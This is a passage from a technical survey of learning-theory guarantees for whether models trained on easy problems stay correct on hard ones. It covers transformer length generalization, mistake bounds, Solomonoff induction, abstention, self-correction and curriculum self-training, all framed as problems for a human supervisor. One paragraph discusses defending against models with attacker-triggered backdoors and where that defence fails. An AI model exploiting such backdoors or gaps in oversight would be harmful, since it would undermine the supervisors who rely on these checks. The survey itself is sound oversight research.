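The equation $x^2=61(y+1)^2+1$, where $x$ and $y$ are non-negative integers, shows how long the strings can get. Its smallest solution has $x=1{,}766{,}319{,}049$. A string that represents this solution needs a letter for every unit of $x^2$, so it has more than $3\times10^{18}$ letters. On all shorter strings, the program for this equation gives the same answers as "reject all", just as "length at least 5" did on strings of up to four symbols. This equation has a known solution, but no general method could determine how long a supervisor must wait before concluding that an arbitrary program rejects everything.

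This result doesn't contradict the two-layer bound of Chen and colleagues, because their programs can't compare a count with a fixed constant such as 4. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that those programs therefore can't recognise brackets of limited depth, however large $T$ and $K$ are.

Computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so real transformers round inside attention as well. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that such transformers can count only up to some limit, and that there is a computable bound on the string length sufficient to single out the rule. This length is exponential in the size of the model, and in the worst case the learner needs strings that long. For example, a program for "accept strings with at least $2^{20}$ *a*'s" can be short, because the number takes only 21 binary digits, but "reject all" gives the same answers on every string of fewer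 than 1,048,576 symbols.

The threshold has to cover the worst rule of a given complexity, so the data may single out a particular rule much earlier. A trained transformer may also extrapolate correctly while other rules still fit the data. A supervisor who knows only the model's size can't tell whether either has happened. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues add that their learner is given every string up to a certain length and fits them all perfectly, so real training on limited data can't offer a better guarantee.

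### Approximate agreement

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, relax the requirement that two rules agree exactly. They study *limit transformers*, idealised models that accept strings of any length. They look for an $N$ such that any two of these models whose outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every string up to length $N$ differ by at most a constant multiple of $\epsilon$ on every string.

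The proof that such an $N$ exists constructs, for any long string, a short one on which each model gives nearly the same output as on the long one. In a one-layer model, the output on a long string depends mainly on the share of each symbol among the positions that get the most attention, so the short string only needs to have nearly the same shares. Since the two models nearly agree on the short string, they also nearly agree on the long one.

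For one-layer models that work with $p$ bits of precision, the sufficient length is proportional to the larger of

$$2^{p/\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{L^2\Delta^7V^6\tau^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the number of symbols in the vocabulary, $L$ measures the size of the model's weights and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. The model's information about absolute position repeats every $\Delta$ positions, and the model can treat roughly the last $\tau$ symbols differently from the rest. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the second expression by 64, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by four. Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound for a class of two-layer models with unlimited precision. In that bound, the length can grow exponentially with the first layer's weights.

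The outputs of these two-layer models change smoothly with the shares of symbols, whereas C-RASP programs rely on sharp cut-offs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that this difference is why the bound is compatible with their impossibility result. One extra symbol can't greatly change a smooth model's output, which rules out the kind of program their proof depends on.

Another theorem by Izzo and colleagues assumes a small average difference on random strings instead of a small difference on every string. An average difference of $\epsilon$ at the training lengths then guarantees only that the difference at other lengths is at most proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. The theorem also requires short and long strings to contain similar mixtures of symbols. Izzo and colleagues point out that some such condition is unavoidable, because no training length is enough if long strings consist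 of symbols that never appear in short ones. Columns that carry are symbols of this kind, since they never appear in carry-free addition.

### A few long strings or many short ones

A supervisor will rarely have a label for every string up to the threshold. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) works out what can be guaranteed from a random sample of strings. The results cover transformers that have any number of layers and round every number, including those inside attention.

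Such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. An automaton that runs the learned and the correct transformer side by side, and moves to a permanent "disagreed" state as soon as their outputs differ, also has this property. Let $C$ be an upper bound on the number of steps in this combined automaton's longest chain of states. The combined automaton can reach each of its reachable states within $C$ symbols, so two transformers that agree on all strings up to length $C$ agree on every string.

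A random string of length $C$ may be very unlikely to reach the end of the chain. If the alphabet has $s$ symbols and only one of them leads forward at each step, the chance is $s^{-C}$. Longer strings have more opportunities to move forward. For a string of $K$ symbols, the chance of reaching a final state is at least

$$a_C(K)=\Pr[\text{at least } C \text{ successes in } K \text{ trials with chance } 1/s \text{ each}].$$

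Suppose the learner fits $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error on random strings up to any greater length is at most

$$\frac{B}{N\,a_C(K)},$$

where $B$ depends on the sizes of the two transformers, the precision, the alphabet and $\delta$, but not on $N$ or $K$.

With two symbols and $C=10$, the chance $a_C(K)$ is $1/1024$ for strings of length 10 and about 0.59 for strings of length 20. Doubling the length cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600, and the total number of symbols by about 300. Beyond length 20, longer strings help little because $a_C(K)$ can't exceed 1. In general, Henry and colleagues find that increasing the length from $C$ to $sC$ reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of at least $s^C/2$.

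The first half of this guarantee is an ordinary i.i.d. bound, which limits the error on random strings of up to $K$ symbols. One of the paper's learners picks a network at random from all those that fit the data, like a PAC-Bayes learner with a uniform prior. The second half follows from the automaton's one-way structure. By length $K$, most strings have led the automaton to a state it never leaves, so further symbols reveal few new disagreements.

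Henry and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers by gradient descent on three kinds of task, including detecting whether every symbol in an alphabet had appeared. They kept only the runs with perfect training accuracy and tested those models on strings five times as long as the training strings. As predicted, slightly longer training strings could replace a large number of short ones. Tasks that required a larger transformer needed more and longer training strings, while the size of the trained network had relatively little effect.

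The theory doesn't yield usable numbers for real models, because any valid $C$ must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the model's arithmetic can represent, which is in the tens of thousands for 16-bit numbers. The practical advice amounts to labelling harder cases, so it has limited value for a supervisor whose labels run out as problems get longer. It is more useful where long strings take a lot of compute to process but are no harder to label.

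### Other orders of difficulty

A threshold for length doesn't carry over to other measures of difficulty, such as how hard a theorem is to prove or how many steps ahead a plan must look. Yang, Li and colleagues prove this for any infinite class of yes-or-no rules with only finitely many rules at each level of complexity. For any rate of growth, some order of the inputs makes the number of batches needed to identify the rule grow faster than that rate as complexity increases. This holds even for automata, whose threshold for length is only $2c-2$.

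A well-chosen order can have the opposite effect. At most $m-1$ inputs are needed to tell $m$ different rules apart. All the rules start in one group, and while any group still contains two rules, we add an input on which those two differ. Each input splits at least one group, so there are at most $m-1$ steps. Yang, Li and colleagues use a similar construction to order the inputs so that the first $m$ batches separate the first $m$ rules on a list. When the equivalence problem is undecidable, no computer can produce such an order for rules listed by complexity, because that would give the computable threshold that Chen and colleagues ruled out.

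Even when a computer can find the inputs that separate the rules, the supervisor may not be able to label those inputs, as with the sums that separate rules A and B.

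## Guarantees when answers to hard cases arrive later

*Online learning* is a branch of learning theory that assumes nothing about where problems come from or what order they arrive in. Some of its bounds favour short rules, as the Occam bound does. These bounds cover hard cases, because there is no training distribution for those cases to fall outside. But most of them limit the number of errors made by a learner that finds out the right answers as it goes along, so they don't support an inference to hard cases from easy ones alone.

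### One mistake per bit

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes learning as a sequence of trials. In each trial the learner receives a problem, predicts the answer, sees the right answer and updates. An adversary may choose the problems. The goal is to limit the total number of mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

Suppose the learner starts by giving each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$, such as $2^{-|h|}$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For each problem, it predicts the answer with the most total weight among the remaining rules. When the right answer arrives, it discards every rule that got the problem wrong. With equal weights and yes-or-no questions, this is the *halving algorithm*.

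Let $W$ be the total weight of the rules that remain. If the prediction was wrong, the right answer had no more weight behind it than the predicted one, so it had at most half of $W$. Only its supporters survive. Each mistake therefore cuts $W$ at least in half, and after $m$ mistakes $W\le 2^{-m}$. The learner never discards the correct rule $f$, so $W\ge P(f)$. Combining the two gives

$$m\le\log_2\frac{1}{P(f)}.$$

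With weights $2^{-|h|}$, the right-hand side is $|f|$, which *Online learning* (Blum, 2025) describes as one mistake per bit of the target. If the correct rule is rule A, which carries and takes 160 bits to write down, the learner makes at most 160 mistakes on any sequence of additions, whatever their difficulty or order.

This result depends on the vote. A learner that uses the shortest surviving rule may discard only one rule per mistake, as Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) point out in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. In an example from Blum, a device fails above some unknown temperature, a whole number between 0 and $2^{20}-1$. If the temperature climbs one degree at a time, a learner that always assumes the lowest limit that fits the data could be wrong more than a million times, whereas a learner that takes the vote is wrong at most 20 times. No computer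 could take such a vote for general rules.

### When the mistakes can happen

The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. Blum notes that a learner may see the same examples over and over and learn nothing new, which is fine as long as it makes no mistakes either. For example, a learner could get a million easy additions right and learn nothing new from them.

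As an extreme case, suppose $2^{160}$ equally weighted rules agree on every easy problem but, between them, give every possible combination of answers to 160 particular hard yes-or-no questions. Seeing a million easy problems would rule out none of them. Whatever a deterministic learner then answers on the hard questions, one of the rules gives the opposite answer every time. If that rule is correct, the learner gets the first 160 hard cases it meets wrong, making every mistake the bound allows.

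Easy cases reduce the allowance of future mistakes whenever they eliminate rules, even if the learner predicted their answers correctly. After the easy cases, at most $\log_2(W/P(f))$ mistakes remain. For example, if the rules that fit the easy additions have a total weight of $2^{-119}$, at most 41 mistakes remain when A is correct. Rule B, which doesn't carry, accounts for only one of them.

A different choice of weights would lower the allowance for A but raise it for other rules. Littlestone and Warmuth prove this for collections of rules in which every combination of answers occurs on some problem. If a deterministic learner guarantees at most $m_i$ mistakes when rule $i$ is correct, then $\sum_i 2^{-m_i}<2$. This resembles the Kraft inequality, with mistakes in place of bits. They also describe a variant for cases where the correct rule changes partway through the sequence. Each change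 adds a number of mistakes proportional to the logarithm of the number of rules.

A long run of right answers doesn't show that the mistakes are over, unless the problems are i.i.d. If they are, Blum turns a mistake bound into an ordinary guarantee by waiting until the learner's current rule gets enough examples right in a row. With a bound of 160 mistakes, about 970 correct answers in a row are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence. Rule B passes this test on easy additions even though it is wrong on every hard one.

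The supervisor's greater difficulty is that the learner must see the right answers to hard problems. If nobody provides them, the learner never discards B, and there is no bound on the number of mistakes it makes.

The bound is more useful when events supply the answers, as they do for weather forecasts, but delay weakens it. Suppose the learner answers hard problems in batches of 1,000 and sees the right answers only at the end of each batch. A single mistake in a batch still halves the weight, so at most 160 batches contain mistakes. But all 1,000 answers in each of those batches could be wrong, for a total of 160,000 mistakes.

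### Solomonoff's bound

Ray Solomonoff proved a similar result for predictions that are probabilities. *Solomonoff induction* mixes the predictions of all possible programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. Suppose a source $\mu$ produces a sequence of bits, and some program of $K$ bits computes its probabilities. The mixture $M$ then gives every sequence $x$ a probability of at least $c\,\mu(x)$, where $c$ is a positive constant of about $2^{-K}$. It follows that the KL divergences between the two predictions, added up over the whole sequence, have an expected total of at most $\ln(1/c)$. The squared difference between two probabilities for a bit is at most half the KL divergence, which gives

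$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\sum_{t}\bigl(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln\frac1c\;\approx\;\frac{K\ln 2}{2}.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before position $t$. Solomonoff gives this form in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, for a mixture normalised so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. For a 160-bit source, the total expected squared error is at most about 55, however long the sequence is. The main term in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is $K\ln 2$, which is twice as large because it counts the error for both symbols.

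In another version, for questions and answers, if a program of $k$ bits describes how the answers depend on the questions, the total expected squared error over all the symbols in the answers is less than $k\ln 2$. The questions need not come from any fixed distribution, so this version seems to apply directly to a move from easy problems to hard ones. Solomonoff considers a system that is asked many questions about algebra until its errors are small and is then asked about linguistics. He would not expect the errors to stay small, because a program that can answer both kinds of question is much longer, so $k$ rises. In the addition example, B's 120 bits would allow a total error of about 83, while A's 160 bits allow about 111, and the whole difference can fall on problems with carries.

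A finite total implies that the errors eventually shrink to nothing. Solomonoff concludes that the error on individual bits must fall faster than $1/n$, which is slightly too strong because a finite total still allows occasional errors above $1/n$. The *Treatise* correctly states that, for predictable sequences, the error is below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of positions $t$. But the hard cases could be those exceptions. If they occurred only at positions 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on, they would make up a vanishing fraction of the sequence.

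Chernov and colleagues give an example in which the error occurs on the first new case. Their sequence is $l$ 0s followed by 1s forever. After the 0s, $M$ gives the first 1 a probability of at most about $2^{-K(l)}$, where $K(l)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $l$. For most values of $l$ near a million, this is less than about one in a million, up to a constant factor. According to the *Treatise*, $M$ would give an exception a higher probability after 1,000,000 identical observations than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 is simpler to describe.

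The chance of error at an individual position $n$ in a computable sequence is also at most $C\cdot 2^{-K(n)}$, where $C$ depends on the complexity of the whole sequence. This bound is uninformative at the switch from zeros to ones, because describing the sequence requires specifying where the switch occurs, which makes $C$ too large. An i.i.d. assumption would allow a bound on the error at a chosen moment, because the next case would then resemble the earlier ones.

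Chernov and colleagues also bound a learner's future error after it has seen some data. The bound depends on the number of bits needed to describe the source given those data, plus a term for the length of the data. Suppose a sequence repeats one random picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Solomonoff's original bound is in the millions, because the picture takes about 6.3 million bits to describe. But after the first copy, the source is fully known, and the new bound is a small constant. Easy additions are less informative than that first picture, because they don't show how to handle a carry.

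### Regret against better-informed predictors

Ebtekar and colleagues drop the assumption that a computable source produced the data. They measure *log loss*, which charges a predictor one bit for each halving of the probability it gave to what happened. *Regret* is how much more a predictor loses than some rival. Their version of Solomonoff induction, $M^q$, can consult $q$, a record of all the information available to the learner, such as software libraries and the contents of the web. For any data $x$, even data chosen by an adversary, and any rival predictor $\mu_p$ with code $p$,

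$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le I^q(p:x)+\text{constant}.$$

The term $I^q(p:x)$ is the information that the rival's code $p$ holds about the data $x$ beyond what is in $q$. It measures how many bits shorter the description of $x$ becomes when $p$ is available as well as $q$. A rival whose code contains next year's sports results can win by a wide margin, but nobody could write that code today.

The new bound grows only with the part of the rival's code that helps predict the data, rather than with its full length, as older bounds do. For example, a rival that uses an endless supply of random bits has infinitely long code, but that code may contain almost no information about the data.

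Suppose $q$ includes an arithmetic textbook. Rule A's code then adds almost no information to $q$, and $M^q$ can't do much worse than A on sums with carries. If $q$ contains nothing about carrying, A's code might supply 40 bits of new information about the answers. The bound then allows $M^q$ to lose to A by about 40 bits, and it could lose all of them on the first hard problem by giving the correct answer a probability as low as $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion.

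The guarantee is also only relative. Ebtekar and colleagues write that they cannot be sure $M^q$ will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will be substantially better. If every predictor people could build fails on the hard cases, $M^q$ may fail too. Their earlier count of the functions that fit the data still applies to unseen inputs. $M^q$ is also incomputable, and every computable predictor can have infinite regret against some other computable predictor.

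### Refusing to answer

A learner can also avoid mistakes by refusing to answer when the rules that fit the data disagree. *Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, introduced the KWIK framework for such learners. The learner must either answer correctly or say that it doesn't know, and it sees the right answer only when it refuses.

Balsubramani's survey *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes the simplest method for a finite class of rules. The learner answers only if all the surviving rules agree. Otherwise it refuses, then discards the rules that turn out to be wrong. If the correct rule is in the class, it always survives, so every answer the learner gives is right. Each refusal removes at least one rule, so a class of $N$ rules leads to at most $N-1$ refusals. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025)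 cites a proof that answering only under full agreement is optimal.

A learner that considers only A and B answers every easy problem and refuses the first hard one. If someone then provides the right answer, it discards B and never refuses again. If nobody ever labels a hard case, it refuses every hard problem, so it makes no mistakes but does none of the work the supervisor wanted.

For some classes, the learner needs no hard labels. Balsubramani describes a method for learning noiseless linear functions of $n$ numbers. The learner answers whenever the new input is a linear combination of inputs whose answers it has seen, and it refuses at most $n$ times. The sum of two ten-digit numbers is a linear function of their 20 digits, because it adds up each digit times its place value. Twenty easy problems, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, are enough to determine the function. The learner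 then correctly answers every sum with carries without having seen one. This works because the designer chose a class that excludes rule B, which is not linear.

When the class is large, a learner that must never be wrong may have to refuse very often. Suppose exactly one of the $2^{20}$ strings of 20 bits has the answer "yes". A learner that may guess can say "no" until it is wrong, which happens once, while a learner that must never be wrong may have to refuse 1,048,575 times. Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of refusals if the learner sees the right answer after every trial. With $k$ mistakes allowed, a learner needs at most $(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$ refusals for a class of $N$ rules. For $N=2^{20}$, that is 2,048 refusals with one mistake and 128 with three.

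A Bayesian learner can ignore rules that have very little weight. Suppose it answers only when rules with more than $1-\tau$ of the surviving weight agree. The rules that disagree then have less than $\tau$ in total. The correct rule's share of the surviving weight never falls, because the learner never discards that rule. If that share is at least $\tau$ after the easy cases, the correct rule can't be among those that disagree, so every answer the learner gives is right. This guarantee also requires no labels for hard cases.

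But the threshold may have to be very strict. If A and B are the only rules with much weight after the easy cases, A's share is about $2^{-40}$. A learner that requires 99.9999% confidence will still give B's answer to every hard problem and be wrong each time. To avoid these errors, it must refuse to answer unless its confidence is within about one part in a trillion of 100%, and then it refuses every problem with a carry. It could still give some of the digits. For 357 + 416, the two rules differ only in the tens digit.

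If someone supplies the right answer after each refusal, the surviving weight falls by at least a fraction $\tau$ each time. The number of refusals is therefore at most $\ln(1/P(f))/\tau$, which is 460 when $P(f)$ and $\tau$ are both 1%. The supervisor could also treat the prior weights as real probabilities and accept that each answer the learner gives is wrong with probability less than $\tau$. But the supervisor would then have to believe, after the easy cases, that the odds against carrying are a trillion to one, when the only evidence for those odds is that B takes 40 fewer bits to write down.

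Balsubramani compares refusal to a family doctor sending a puzzling patient to a specialist. Refusals are similarly useful to a supervisor who can get a few hard problems answered at great expense, because they show which problems the remaining rules disagree on. But if the correct rule is missing from the class, the remaining rules can all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner won't refuse. For example, a learner that considers B but not A answers every hard problem incorrectly and never refuses.

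## Reducing hard cases to cases that can be labelled or checked

A supervisor who can't answer a hard problem may be able to replace it with problems that a person or a program can answer. If these substitutes come from a distribution on which someone has trained or tested a model, an ordinary generalization bound applies to them. The supervisor must then work out the answer to the original problem from the answers to the substitutes.

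### Correcting a program that is usually right

*Self-correction* turns a program that is right on most inputs into a procedure that is almost certainly right on any given input. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994) developed it for functions such as multiplication in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. Warmbrand (2003) explains their results in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*.

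The method needs an identity that links a function's value at one input to its values at others. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to $M-1$, with addition wrapping round at $M$, and the function is linear, so that $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$. Then for every $r$,

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r).$$

To find $f(x)$, we draw $r$ uniformly at random, run the program $P$ on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtract.

Suppose $P$ is wrong on a fraction $e$ of all $M$ inputs. Since $r$ is uniform, $P(r)$ is wrong with probability $e$. Adding a fixed $x$ only shifts the numbers round the circle, so $x+r$ is uniform too, and $P(x+r)$ is also wrong with probability $e$. The difference is right whenever both calls are right. Therefore, for every $x$,

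$$\Pr_r\bigl[P(x+r)-P(r)\neq f(x)\bigr]\le 2e.$$

The probability is over $r$ alone. Even if $P$ is always wrong on $x$ itself, the procedure is correct on $x$ with probability at least $1-2e$.

Repeating the procedure with fresh values of $r$ and taking the most common answer makes the result more reliable whenever $e$ is below a quarter. If $e$ is 5%, one attempt fails at most 10% of the time. A vote among five attempts fails only if at least three of them do, which happens less than 0.9% of the time. With fifteen attempts, the bound falls to about one in 30,000.

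The user also has to know that $e$ is small, and can test this without knowing any right answers. One test draws two random inputs and checks whether $P(x_1+x_2)=P(x_1)+P(x_2)$. A program that always answers 0 would pass, so a second test checks that $P$ changes by the right amount when its input goes up by one. In Warmbrand's version for multiplication with remainders, about 6,900 tests of the first kind and 190 of the second are enough to pass a program with an error rate below 1/864 and to fail one with an error rate above 1/16, each with 99% confidence.

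This depends on $P$ being right on most inputs drawn from the whole range. Suppose $M$ is a million and the easy inputs are the numbers below 1,000. A program that is right on all of those and wrong on all others has $e=99.9\%$, so the bound of $2e$ is vacuous. Drawing $r$ from the small numbers doesn't help, because if $x$ is 700,000 then $x+r$ is also large. We could cut $x$ into pieces below 1,000, but that takes at least 701 pieces, and a mistake on any of them can make the answer wrong. Someone who knows that $f$ is linear could also compute $f(x)$ from $f(1)$, but would then have little need for the program.

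Rule B, which adds without carrying, cannot be corrected because it is wrong on more than 99% of random ten-digit sums. The linearity test would expose it if the person running the test could add correctly. But the imaginary labeller who never learned to carry would also do the test's additions without carrying. Rule B is exactly linear under that kind of addition, so it would pass every time.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to trained models that may contain a *backdoor*, a hidden flaw that an attacker can trigger. Its example is a program for adding and subtracting modulo $n$ that is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, we draw a random $u$ and have the program compute $x+u$, then $y-u$, then the sum of the two results. The chance that at least one of the three calls fails is at most 45%, so a majority vote over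 repeated runs still works. The errors must be scattered, though. A program that got every sum involving $x$ wrong would defeat the method, because the first call always involves $x$, even though such sums are a tiny share of the total. The paper's guarantees for trained models require the true answers to have a suitable structure, such as being nearly linear, and each query, taken alone, to look like a draw from the training distribution.

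Some nonlinear functions also have identities of this kind. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) cites Richard Lipton's result that a polynomial of degree $d$ over a large enough finite field can be recovered from its values at $d+1$ random points. If a program is wrong on a fraction $e$ of inputs, the recovered value is wrong with probability at most $(d+1)e$. For a polynomial of degree 10, the program must therefore be wrong less than 4.5% of the time for this bound to guarantee that voting works. For forty years experts had to find such identities by hand. Erata and colleagues built a system that found them for 64 of 80 mathematical functions, including the first known for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. All of these functions have known formulas, but there is no obvious identity for checking whether a research plan is sound.

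### Climbing one level at a time

Another procedure moves the training distribution towards the hard cases in small steps. The supervisor supplies labelled problems at difficulty level 1 and unlabelled problems at higher levels. A model trains on level 1 and then answers the problems at level 2. A filter discards answers that look wrong, and the model trains on the rest before moving to level 3. The model eventually trains on every level, mostly on its own answers.

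Without a filter, mistakes build up. Suppose a model with error $e_t$ at level $t$ labels that level's problems, and training on those labels gives a model with error

$$e_{t+1}=A\,e_t+\eta$$

at the next level. Here $\eta$ is the new error due to the extra difficulty, and $A$ is the factor by which old mistakes carry over. Starting from no errors, the error after $L$ steps is $\eta(A^L-1)/(A-1)$, or simply $L\eta$ if $A=1$. With $\eta=0.1\%$ and $A=1$, it reaches 10% after a hundred steps. With $A=1.1$ it is 5.7% after twenty steps and 44% after forty, and the model is useless before the fiftieth. A filter that keeps the right answers and removes 90% of the wrong ones cuts $A$ from 1.1 to about 0.11, and the error then settles near 0.11% however long the climb.

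*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tested this on arithmetic with small transformers. In one experiment, a model was first trained on two million labelled sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each later round, it labelled 50,000 sums one digit longer and trained on those too. Its accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits without any filtering of the labels it generated.

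Addition in the usual order was harder. A model that started with labelled sums of up to 10 digits got worse after a few rounds and then collapsed. The researchers had noticed that wrong answers to longer problems were often too short, so they discarded answers that were clearly shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

Multiplication needed more help, since a model given labelled problems with factors of up to five digits got only 13.7% of six-by-six-digit products right after seven unfiltered rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it, much as a cautious learner refuses to answer when its remaining rules disagree. On five-by-six-digit products, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers kept were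 correct. Combining voting with the length filter gave nearly perfect results up to nine-by-nine digits. A faster schedule reached ten-by-ten in 19 rounds instead of 41, but it used test accuracy to decide how much to increase the difficulty each round, which a supervisor without labels for the hard problems couldn't measure.

Lee and colleagues also added wrong labels to see what triggers a collapse, which they call an "error avalanche". The models tolerated wrong labels up to a threshold, which rose in later rounds. Realistic mistakes, such as dropped digits or digits off by one, did more damage than random numbers. The models also learned their own mistakes, so their accuracy on problems they had mislabelled fell during training.

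These filters catch mistakes that vary from model to model or change the length of the answer. If the labelled sums had contained no carries and all five models had learned rule B, they would have agreed on every wrong answer to a hard problem, and all the answers would have had the same length, so neither filter would have removed anything. Lee and colleagues started from random sums, which contain plenty of carries, so longer problems required more of the same steps but no new ones. They acknowledge that the method assumes a model can already handle problems slightly harder than those it has seen. The method fails on multiplication without written intermediate steps, which doesn't meet that condition.

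### Climbing with a reliable check

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a version with a much stronger filter. An outside check scores every answer at every level, and the model trains only on those that pass. This suits problems that are easier to check than to solve. For example, finding the shortest path through a maze can take a long search, but if the maze has no loops, anyone can confirm a proposed path by following it.

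Suppose the check accepts exactly the right answers. Let $Z$ be the model's average acceptance rate over all questions, $\alpha$ its acceptance rate on the worst question, and $n_t$ the number of accepted answers. If the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of possible models, one of which matches the filtered answers exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the next model's accuracy satisfies

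$$V_{t+1}\ge 1-\frac{Z}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n_t}}.$$

The logarithm is the numerator of an Occam bound in which every model in $\Pi$ has the same weight. The ratio $Z/\alpha$ is new. It is large if the model almost never solves some of the questions, because those questions then hardly appear in the filtered data. With $2^{160}$ possible models, 10,000 accepted answers, $\delta=0.01$ and acceptance rates of 60% on average and 20% at worst, the guaranteed accuracy is 54%. Letting the model try each question several times lowers the ratio and raises the number of accepted answers.

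To follow the process over many rounds, Liu and colleagues assume that on all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions the model's success rate is at least $c$ times its average accuracy. With $n$ questions per round, an accuracy of $x$ in one round then guarantees at least

$$F(x)=1-\gamma-\frac{c_\delta}{c\sqrt n\,\sqrt{x-c_{\delta'}/\sqrt n}}$$

in the next, where $c_\delta=\sqrt{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}$ and $c_{\delta'}=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta')/2}$, and the guarantee fails with probability at most $\delta+\delta'$ per round. Better models get more answers accepted, which gives the next round more data. But the guarantee rises from round to round only if the starting accuracy lies in a certain interval, and it never gets past the interval's upper end.

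For example, with the same $2^{160}$ models, $c=0.5$, $\gamma=0.02$, $\delta=\delta'=0.01$ and 10,000 questions per round, the starting accuracy must be between about 15% and 57%. With 100,000 questions per round, the range widens to about 1.5% to 88%, and a model that starts at 30% is guaranteed 80% accuracy after one round and 87% after two.

Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of spending the same number of questions: one level per round in order of difficulty, or an equal mixture of all levels in every round. They assume that for any model close to the starting one, the accuracies at neighbouring levels satisfy

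$$\left(\frac{i+1}{i}\right)^{\beta'}\le\frac{V_i}{V_{i+1}}\le\left(\frac{i+1}{i}\right)^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta'<\beta.$$

Under this assumption, going through the levels in order gives a better guarantee than mixing them if there are enough questions, the starting accuracy is in the right range, and the levels differ moderately in difficulty. As the number of questions falls towards a critical value, the range of suitable starting accuracies shrinks abruptly. The theorem compares two lower bounds, so it doesn't prove that going in order produces a better model.

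The theorem's upper limit on the ratio amounts to an assumption that some skill carries over from each level to the next. If $\beta=0.4$, a model's accuracy at level 2 must be at least 76% of its accuracy at level 1. No value of $\beta$ allows for rule B, whose accuracy drops to zero on hard additions. The theorem therefore shows what repeated training can achieve when some skill transfers, not that it will transfer. The check is still valuable if the assumption is false. It would reject every answer rule B gave to a sum with carries, leaving nothing to train on, and the supervisor would know that training had failed to progress to harder sums.

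The experiments broadly follow the theory. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, three rounds with 2,400 questions each raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-8B from 27.5% to 30.7%, while rounds of 600 questions lowered it to 23.5%. The small model Llama-3.2-1B started at 3% and did not improve. On an easier set of mathematics questions, Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7%. Strict ordering from easy to hard was often worse than partial ordering. For one kind of arithmetic problem, the partial ordering beat an even mixture by 17 points and the strict one by 11. For finding the nearest whole-number root, strict ordering was almost 7 points worse than the mixture.

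A supervisor with such a check is close to having labels for the hard problems, since each accepted answer is a label. The research tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues have no clear criterion of success, so somebody would first have to build the check.

### Learning the prior

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way for people to label hard problems using what a model has learned from easy ones. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

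Let $D$ be a large set of questions with known answers, and $D^*$ a set of questions without answers, perhaps from a different distribution. In Christiano's example, $D$ holds forecasting questions from past years and $D^*$ holds questions about future years. If people could answer the questions in $D^*$ unaided, they could label a random sample of them and train a network on it. The remaining questions in $D^*$ would then come from the same distribution as the network's training data. But good answers may depend on what can be learned from $D$, and $D$ may be too big for anyone to read.

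The proposal is to put those lessons into a text $Z$, which could contain background facts, explanations and rules of thumb. People judge two things: how plausible $Z$ is in itself, written $\text{Prior}(Z)$, and how likely each answer to a question is if $Z$ is true, written $P_H(y\mid x,Z)$. The chosen text is

$$Z^*=\arg\max_Z\Bigl[\ln\text{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ln P_H(y\mid x,Z)\Bigr].$$

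With the signs reversed, this is the minimum description length principle, except that human judgement, rather than a programming language, determines each text's code length. Nobody has to read all of $D$, because each judgement concerns only $Z$ and at most one question. Networks learn to imitate the judgements so that a computer can score many candidate texts, and they keep training on new human judgements as the search continues.

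People then read $Z^*$ and use it to answer a random sample of questions from $D^*$. A final network $h$ trains on these answers and handles the remaining questions. Let $g(x)$ be the answer people would give to $x$ with the help of $Z^*$. Then

$$L_{D^*}(h)\le\Pr_{x\sim D^*}[h(x)\neq g(x)]+\Pr_{x\sim D^*}[g(x)\neq f(x)].$$

An Occam or PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term, because the network's training sample comes from $D^*$ itself. The second term is the error of well-informed people, and no theorem limits it.

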